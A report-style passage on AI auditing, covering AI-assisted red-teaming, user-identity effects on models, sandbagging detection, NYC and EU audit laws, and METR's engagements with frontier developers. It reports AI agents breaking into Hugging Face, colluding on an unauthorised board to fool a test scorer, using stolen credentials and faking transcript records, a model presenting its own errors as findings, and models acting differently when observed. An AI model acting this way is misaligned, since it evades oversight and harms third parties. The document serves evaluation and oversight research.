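AI can also assist auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make AI shopping assistants misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

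However, the auditors often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change. The suggested attacks could also narrow what people tried next. This is good evidence that AI helps people find more failures, but much weaker evidence that people catch the AI's mistakes. A company may get little protection from a person whose only role is to approve the results.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the agents had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. They also thought someone would have to test and maintain the auditing agents, which means automation creates some new work for the same kind of staff.

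*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) sets out a more direct test of whether AI help makes people better at finding errors. Reviewers look for mistakes planted in a paper written by an AI agent. Some reviewers have only the paper and its code, while others can also question an audit agent. A language model creates 25 errors for each paper and labels each one easy, medium or hard to find. The labels are useful because an assistant that finds only easy errors saves experts little time. However, they may not match how hard the errors are for reviewers to find.

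### Whether AI can replace scarce staff

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

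The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing feasible experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. This mistake would be especially serious in an audit for dangerous abilities, because it could make a model look safer than it was.

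Epoch published another round with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do this work as well as an employee.

Epoch's employees are researchers rather than auditors, but evaluating a model also involves planning experiments, analysing results and deciding what matters. Some of the other tasks, such as making charts match Epoch's house style, are less relevant to auditing.

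An all-or-nothing standard also gives no credit for a lot of useful work. A draft that meets 80% of the requirements can save time if someone can quickly find and fix its faults. Epoch now partly automates one step, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

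Even writing test questions can require people. The UK AI Security Institute studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly in ambiguous situations. Others asked things like "Are you married?" or requested a cupcake recipe. People were much less direct in a dating conversation, presumably to avoid offending a real match. Their questions were far more varied than machine-generated ones. Wording and context affected whether a model admitted to being an AI more than the choice of model did, so a narrow set of machine-written questions could give a misleading result.

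The effect on staffing depends on whose time the agents save. In the hypothetical cybersecurity evaluation described earlier, engineers spend 40 days running tests and security researchers spend 20 days reading records. Suppose that agents take over three-quarters of both tasks, and that security researchers then spend 10 days checking the agents' work (illustrative figures):

| Staff | Days without agents | Days with agents |
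|---|---|---|
| Security researchers | 47 | 42 |
| Everyone else | 75 | 45 |
| **Total** | **122** | **87** |

With the agents, the evaluation needs 29% fewer days overall, but only 11% fewer from the security researchers, who are the hardest to find. If checking took 15 days instead of 10, the agents wouldn't save the security researchers any time. AI can let a small team test much more, but on present evidence it is a poor substitute for the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

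### Models that recognise the tester

A tester's identity can also affect the results. In *user awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models learned who the user was from an email address and a short memory file, much as they might in everyday use.

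The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it marked other answers more harshly by 0.11 points out of 10. Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

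The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. The researchers compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users, and 22 of the models expressed less confidence with her. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the records from the wider comparison, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. A tester who reads only the reasoning would miss most of the effect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

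Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real, important users. Evaluators could also affect their own results by logging in with a work email address from a well-known safety organisation. In Transluce's study, the employer's name alone shifted Claude's behaviour in the same direction as a famous name, though less strongly.

To avoid this, a tester needs to know what information the software gives the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives the model the email address of the user's account, and the model may also find a name in folders or settings. The tester then has to repeat tasks under different identities and analyse the differences.

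Such tests can require many requests. By the formula given earlier, if a model treated 20% of an ordinary user's requests as suspicious (an illustrative figure), a tester would need about 400 requests per identity to detect a fall of 7.3 percentage points. Using the same requests for both identities would usually reduce this number.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that a random sample of real conversations doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Auditors can use real conversations to check whether a model behaves as it did in testing, and artificial tests to explore dangers that haven't yet occurred. To do both, they need access to users' conversations and someone who knows how to protect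 the users' privacy.

Zhong and colleagues did not find the effects obviously harmful in the situations they tested. They worry more that a model could learn to hide its abilities from evaluators or to manipulate powerful people.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

The detection rates for planted faults could be higher or lower than those in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, while a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse, which would make it harder to find. But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging exercise, skilled people were trying to fool the investigators, which is more like auditing a dishonest developer than looking for an accident.

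The sandbagging investigators had a fairly realistic amount of time, 48 hours per model over both phases, compared with the roughly 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1's safeguards. The models were less realistic, because AuditBench's main results and both sandbagging models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than the models that auditors of frontier developers now examine.

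The experiments also test only part of an auditor's job. The investigators received a model and a clear question. They didn't have to negotiate access, find missing records or notice that an employee was avoiding a subject. Someone who only queried a pymetrics model would not have discovered that staff could upload it without running the bias test.

The experiments also don't show how often faults occur in ordinary use. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that its estimates of how often models misbehave come from a search designed to find interesting failures. One model may look better than another simply because the testers didn't find the situation where it was most likely to misbehave.

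Still, experiments with planted faults have a big advantage over real audits because someone knows the right answer. If an auditor reports that a model has no hidden objective, usually no one can tell whether the auditor missed one. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by giving its auditors two extra models, one with a planted fault and one without, and not saying which was which. Auditing them would leave less time for the real model, and two models would be too small a sample to show much about a single team. But if many audits included such models, customers and regulators could eventually see how often each firm missed a planted fault or reported a fault in a model that had none.

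## Reports on audits required by law

Two laws that make companies pay for an audit every year have been in force long enough to produce some evidence of what happens under such a requirement, which experiments with planted faults can't show. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines.

### What New York's auditors calculate

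New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide to the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

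The auditor calculates the impact ratio, the same measure that pymetrics used. Suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women:

- Selection rate for men: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%
- Selection rate for women: 24 ÷ 80 = 30%
- Impact ratio for women: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

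Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can do this, and so can software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built to run the law's tests. The problems they met in automating the tests included unreliable data and the range of groups that the data cover.

A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule that pymetrics used, but Local Law 144 imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

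### What takes more skill

To interpret the ratio of 0.75, an auditor first has to consider whether chance could explain it. With so few applicants, a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this big about one time in six. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.13. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The law requires the ratio but does not require a test of whether chance could explain it.

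Missing data can matter even more. Suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and that the tool selected 12 of them. The impact ratio would be 0.90 if all 20 were women and 0.69 if all 20 were men. The spreadsheet does not show who tends to leave the question blank, so an auditor has to find that out another way.

The auditor also has to decide whether the data describe the right people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses Local Law 144 as a case study, explains that an audit normally relies on records of the tool's past use, sometimes by other employers. Combining records can hide a problem at one employer or in one job, as it did with the pymetrics results. The city's rules leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

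For tools that give scores, the law's measure can mislead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that counting the people above the median ignores differences elsewhere in the range. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, but readers can check this point with simple arithmetic.

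None of these calculations shows whether a tool measures ability. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 but be useless to the employer. Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that US civil rights law is concerned with whether any screening device measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't require this check, which usually takes a psychologist who can analyse the job and compare people's scores with their later performance.

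Some auditors check more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, adds criteria on how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. But the city's rules require only that auditors be impartial and have no stake in the tool or its maker. They set no qualifications, so an employer who wants the cheapest compliant audit can hire someone who does little more than calculate the required ratios.

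### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They may have missed some documents, but a job applicant would probably have missed them too.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell this employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

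Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Groves, who later co-wrote *Going pro?*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners with Metcalf and colleagues for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and the interviewees disagreed so much about who counted as a legitimate auditor that the researchers described four different auditor roles. The law left so much unsettled that auditors, vendors and employers worked out for themselves what it required. Sixteen interviews from the law's early days can't show how common each problem was, but the low number of published audits is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

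*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports, citing the interview study, that only 19 audits were published in the law's first six months. If each had taken ten person-days (an illustrative figure), one full-time and one half-time auditor could have done them all in that time. A law that lets companies decide whether it covers them may create very few jobs for auditors, and so give few people the experience needed for audits under later laws.

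### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 bias audits that companies had posted and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

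These were potential breaches, and some companies may have accounted for more than one. Still, the gap is too wide for differences of opinion to explain, and the Comptroller attributed it to the way DCWP worked. The department had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had technical expertise.

A shortage of AI specialists therefore explains only part of the failure. Both sets of reviewers read the same public documents, and a careful generalist with a good checklist could probably have found many of the problems. The harder faults don't appear in a summary. To find out whether an auditor used the wrong applicants' records, a reviewer would have to question the auditor or the vendor, and would need to know enough statistics to know what to ask.

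DCWP also relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Better call handling would help, but rejected applicants have little reason to complain about a tool they don't know the employer used.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to train staff, write procedures, and use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. Demonstrations will be useful only if the people watching can tell when a vendor has chosen a flattering example.

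### Enforcement in New York in 2026

The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The department has a new Research and Analytics Division to support investigations that depend on data. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

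The department enforces many laws besides Local Law 144, and it needs the same investigators for pricing and subscription cases. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could produce better evidence, but neither it nor the extra staff changes what an auditor must calculate or what qualifications an auditor needs.

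Other places have chosen not to require an audit. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to Illinois's human rights law, in force since January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice. This makes employers responsible for the outcome and requires fewer auditors, though a worker who sues may still need an expert to show that the tool discriminated.

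### How the EU's platform audits work

The DSA gives auditors a much bigger job. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company complies with all of the DSA's obligations. The opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the provision that requires recommendations and a timetable with any opinion other than "positive".

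The DSA requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. They can't accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell related services to the platform for a year before or after the audit. The platform must give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. On paper, these rights are far stronger than those auditors have under the New York law.

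Auditors must also estimate how likely they are to be wrong. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists three kinds of risk from the draft of the detailed rules. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform, because of the kind of service it is, would break a rule if nobody tried to prevent it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop or catch the breach. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors use the same three categories, which gives accountancy firms an advantage.

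Sampling is one way to reduce detection risk. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how sampling and legal analysis of content could contribute to DSA audits. If an auditor draws 60 moderation decisions at random and finds no late notices, the true share of late notices could still be nearly 5%, or almost 50,000 on a platform that makes a million decisions. The auditor needs statistics to choose the sample and often needs a lawyer to judge its contents.

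### Who did the audits

The large accountancy and consulting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Facebook and Instagram, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. In the second round, published in late 2025, only AliExpress and X changed auditors.

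These firms can put many people on a job at once, but their technical depth is harder to judge. The European Commission's standard form for the reports covers the team's members, their tasks and their qualifications, but companies can remove confidential details before publication. Outside researchers usually have only the public version. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of first-round audits of social media platforms, used a sample of non-confidential reports so that others could repeat the work.

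Albert adds that researchers have consistently struggled to tell what methods and evidence the auditors used. It is therefore unclear how many engineers examined a recommendation algorithm, or whether they saw its code.

The DSA doesn't require a report to include the fee or the hours worked, so the cost of these audits is mostly private, but it can be roughly estimated. KPMG's analysis of the second round, described below, divides the duties into more than 65 obligations. If an auditor spent five person-days on each of 65 obligations, at the rate of $2,000 a day used earlier, the audit would take 325 person-days and cost $650,000. Both the five days and the daily rate are illustrative. Some obligations apply only to marketplaces, and others, such as moderation in dozens of languages, could take far longer than five days.

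### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second-round reports on 23 services. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the audits as useful, but its figures are the fullest available. Excluding cases where auditors couldn't reach a conclusion, 79% of opinions on individual obligations were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative in the first round.

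The overall results look far worse. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, one received a positive opinion, one received a positive opinion with comments, and two received none. A platform can meet almost every obligation and still fail overall, so someone who read only the overall opinions would learn little about which platforms had serious problems.

Auditors were strictest about the obligations with the clearest rules. One obligation is to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. An auditor can check this against dates and templates, and 43% of the opinions on it were negative. Another is to take reasonable and effective measures against "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Only 9% of the opinions on that were negative, while 43% were positive with comments and 17% reached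 no conclusion. The more likely explanation seems to be that auditors found it easier to fail a client for missing a deadline, though platforms may be better at managing risks to elections than at sending notices on time.

Albert's reading of the first round supports this explanation. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a response. The DSA requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new assessment is needed. They avoided judging whether a particular feature should have triggered one, because they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

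#### Recommendation algorithms

The DSA requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what their algorithms recommend. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. KPMG found no negative opinions on these duties in the second round of audits, whereas in the first, between 13% and 25% of the opinions on each part were negative. Many platforms still gave too little detail about how much weight each factor had.

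This is a fairly narrow test. A platform might correctly list "accounts you follow" and "time spent watching" and offer a feed without profiling, while its main feed steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. That harm falls under the vaguer duties on systemic risk. An auditor looking for it would probably have to run test accounts or study the platform's data, and would need someone who understands adolescent health to interpret the results.

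Auditors examining recommendation systems could not rely only on a platform's internal controls, such as required approvals for changes, and had to test at least some of the results directly. They often had to do the same when they examined platforms' compliance departments, because records of who had approved what were missing.

#### Opinions withheld

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important questions. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which in many cases advises auditors not to give an opinion on an obligation that the European Commission is already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal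 trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

FTI Consulting did not follow this advice when it audited X. It gave negative opinions on parts of X's risk assessment and mitigation even though the Commission was investigating them. For example, X said its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts, instead of removing them, reduced risk. FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk, and that X hadn't assessed this. FTI needed some understanding of how the platform worked to make this objection, but no access to the Commission's files.

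X declined to carry out these recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. The DSA doesn't prevent companies from changing auditors, and they may have good reasons to do so. But auditors who see that X replaced FTI have a commercial reason to be cautious, however technically skilled their staff are.

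Auditors also treated similar facts differently. KPMG reports that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the second round, but X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were under way. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of any service in the second. KPMG's counting method may explain part of that increase, because Wikipedia's auditor rated whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each rating to every obligation in the article.

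### The 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third round of reports on 1 December. Companies had begun publishing them in late November, and some were still missing. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults.

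Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors more definite criteria to test against than they have for most other systemic risks. Once all the reports are out, comparing them could show whether auditors' opinions on child protection have become firmer than those on elections or public health.

The documents are so long that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a searchable library that AI assistants can query. The library makes it easier to find passages and compare companies, but the search can miss passages that use different words from the query, and the extracted text sometimes contains errors. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

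### The two laws compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hiring and promotion tools that employers rely on heavily | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| Criteria | A fixed calculation, with no pass mark | Dozens of obligations, from deadlines to systemic risks |
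| Required auditor skill | None specified | Risk management and technical competence |
| Auditor's access | Whatever the employer or vendor supplies | A legal right to relevant data, premises and answers |
| Official reader | A city consumer agency | The Commission, with its own technical centre |

The DSA makes audits harder for companies to avoid than they are in New York. The Commission designates each service and publishes its decision, so a missing report is easy to notice. KPMG noted in January that Temu and XNXX had not published theirs. In New York, nobody has a list of the employers that should have published a report.

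The Commission can also do more with the audit reports it reads. Its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency employs specialists who study platforms' systems, and the Commission charges the platforms a fee to fund supervision. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information by the end of 2025, leading to 15 investigations, of which one had ended in a fine and two in binding commitments. In 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million. These powers have not made the audits more informative on the subjects under investigation. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally responded to auditors' practice of withholding opinions.

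A regulator can learn whether auditors are doing a good job by repeating only some of their work. The Comptroller's staff exposed the weakness of New York's reviews by rereading 32 documents. The Commission could ask its specialists to repeat the technical tests in a few audits each year and publish how often they reached a different result. This would take far fewer experts than checking every audit, and auditors would know that someone competent might examine their work.

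### How far this applies to general-purpose models

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, as a very large search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function will need annual independent audits. Its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of ChatGPT's audience. The auditor will mainly check OpenAI's compliance with the DSA, which is very different from testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The strictest duties begin four months after designation, so the first audit will probably cover 2027.

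Platform audits can also involve AI models built into the platforms. X is under investigation over the risk of its chatbot, Grok, producing sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir, it mostly discussed the images as a danger from AI tools outside X. An auditor with experience of image generators would be well placed to challenge that assessment. An auditor who followed the industry group's advice might give no opinion while the investigation continued.

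Local Law 144 would cover a general-purpose model if an employer asked it to score applicants and relied heavily on the scores. The impact ratio would work as well for this model as for any other tool. But the employer could change the results by rewording its instructions, and the developer could change them by updating the model, so a yearly audit might describe a system that no longer existed. The auditor would have to record the exact model and instructions, then repeat the test after any important change.

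The DSA is the closer comparison for the wider dangers of frontier models. Like the DSA audits, those in the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act would examine whether a company manages broad risks properly, and the same large audit firms could supply many of the auditors. These firms are well prepared to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether managers saw the results. Judging whether those tests would have caught a dangerous ability takes a different kind of expert, and the DSA audits provide little evidence that large audit firms have such experts.

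## Case reports of outside evaluators at frontier developers

The EU's platform auditors have a legal right to a company's data, premises and answers, but outside evaluators of frontier models usually get only what the developer agrees to give them. The terms of an engagement can therefore matter as much as the evaluators' skill. METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5.1, often publishes its terms, so readers can follow several of its engagements from request to report.

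### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some agents instead broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

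Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research joined them under contract. OpenAI first offered two days at its offices and later extended this to six days over three visits, so the team spent at most 18 person-days on site. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. At the illustrative rate of $2,000 per person-day used earlier, the on-site work would cost $36,000, about one-eleventh of the value of the credits.

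The team needed so much computing because it had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million tokens (an illustrative figure), or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time would need nearly 80 years to read them all.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators thought it had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

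They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked part of the record, for example by appearing to run one command while running another.

#### Checking the developer's data

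OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board on their second visit. They found that 15 concerned the attack and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

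OpenAI then ran a simple search that the investigators could follow, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. Based on that sample, the missing share could still be about 5%, far below the earlier 70%.

This check changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had faked parts of their transcripts, so a report written after the planned two days would have left this out. The method needs little more than basic statistics and could work in many audits. For example, an auditor of a hiring tool could ask the employer for 100 randomly chosen applications and see whether they all appear in the vendor's data.

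#### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and removed access to it, even for its own researchers.

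They also had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model responsible for about 5% of the attack. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed this didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive. A second analyst agent suggested that the first may have made the incident sound too serious, since the other attackers had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

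A model from another developer might have produced output less sympathetic to the attackers. But the investigators would have had to send confidential records to a competitor unless the model ran on OpenAI's own machines.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked.

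### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. A reviewer of such a report mostly judges its argument and evidence. This requires less access than an investigation but relies more on the developer's honesty.

In the first review, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later review, published in March 2026, METR received five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

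In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its argument about the risk of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took those planned changes into account. Readers could therefore see METR's original objections, which would have been hidden if METR had sent its comments privately and published only a final, more favourable review.

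METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made minor changes but kept their conclusions.

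For the section on automated research, METR had much more information, including a private version of the report with figures that Anthropic had redacted from the public one, and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This differed from Anthropic's judgement about itself, and METR could only have reached an informed view with the private figures.

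Readers can't easily decide who was right. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which to accept. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have both described the evidence honestly and interpreted it well.

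### A pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts and often broke their instructions on hard tasks.

The terms improved on earlier ones that had required METR to get some reports approved. But a company could leave the pilot without a public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the results. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

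The next table compares the developers' control over what METR published. The first row comes from METR's evaluation of an OpenAI coding model, which took place under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

| Engagement | Developer's control over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | METR published it with a note describing this |
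| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Companies could leave silently, redact or anonymise | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI cut quotations and technical details |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose this and whether it mattered | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

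The assessment with the better disclosure terms had most of its best evidence cut, while nothing was cut from the review that Anthropic could have vetoed. This is probably because evaluators with more access see more confidential information. More access can therefore lead to better-informed conclusions that outsiders find harder to check.

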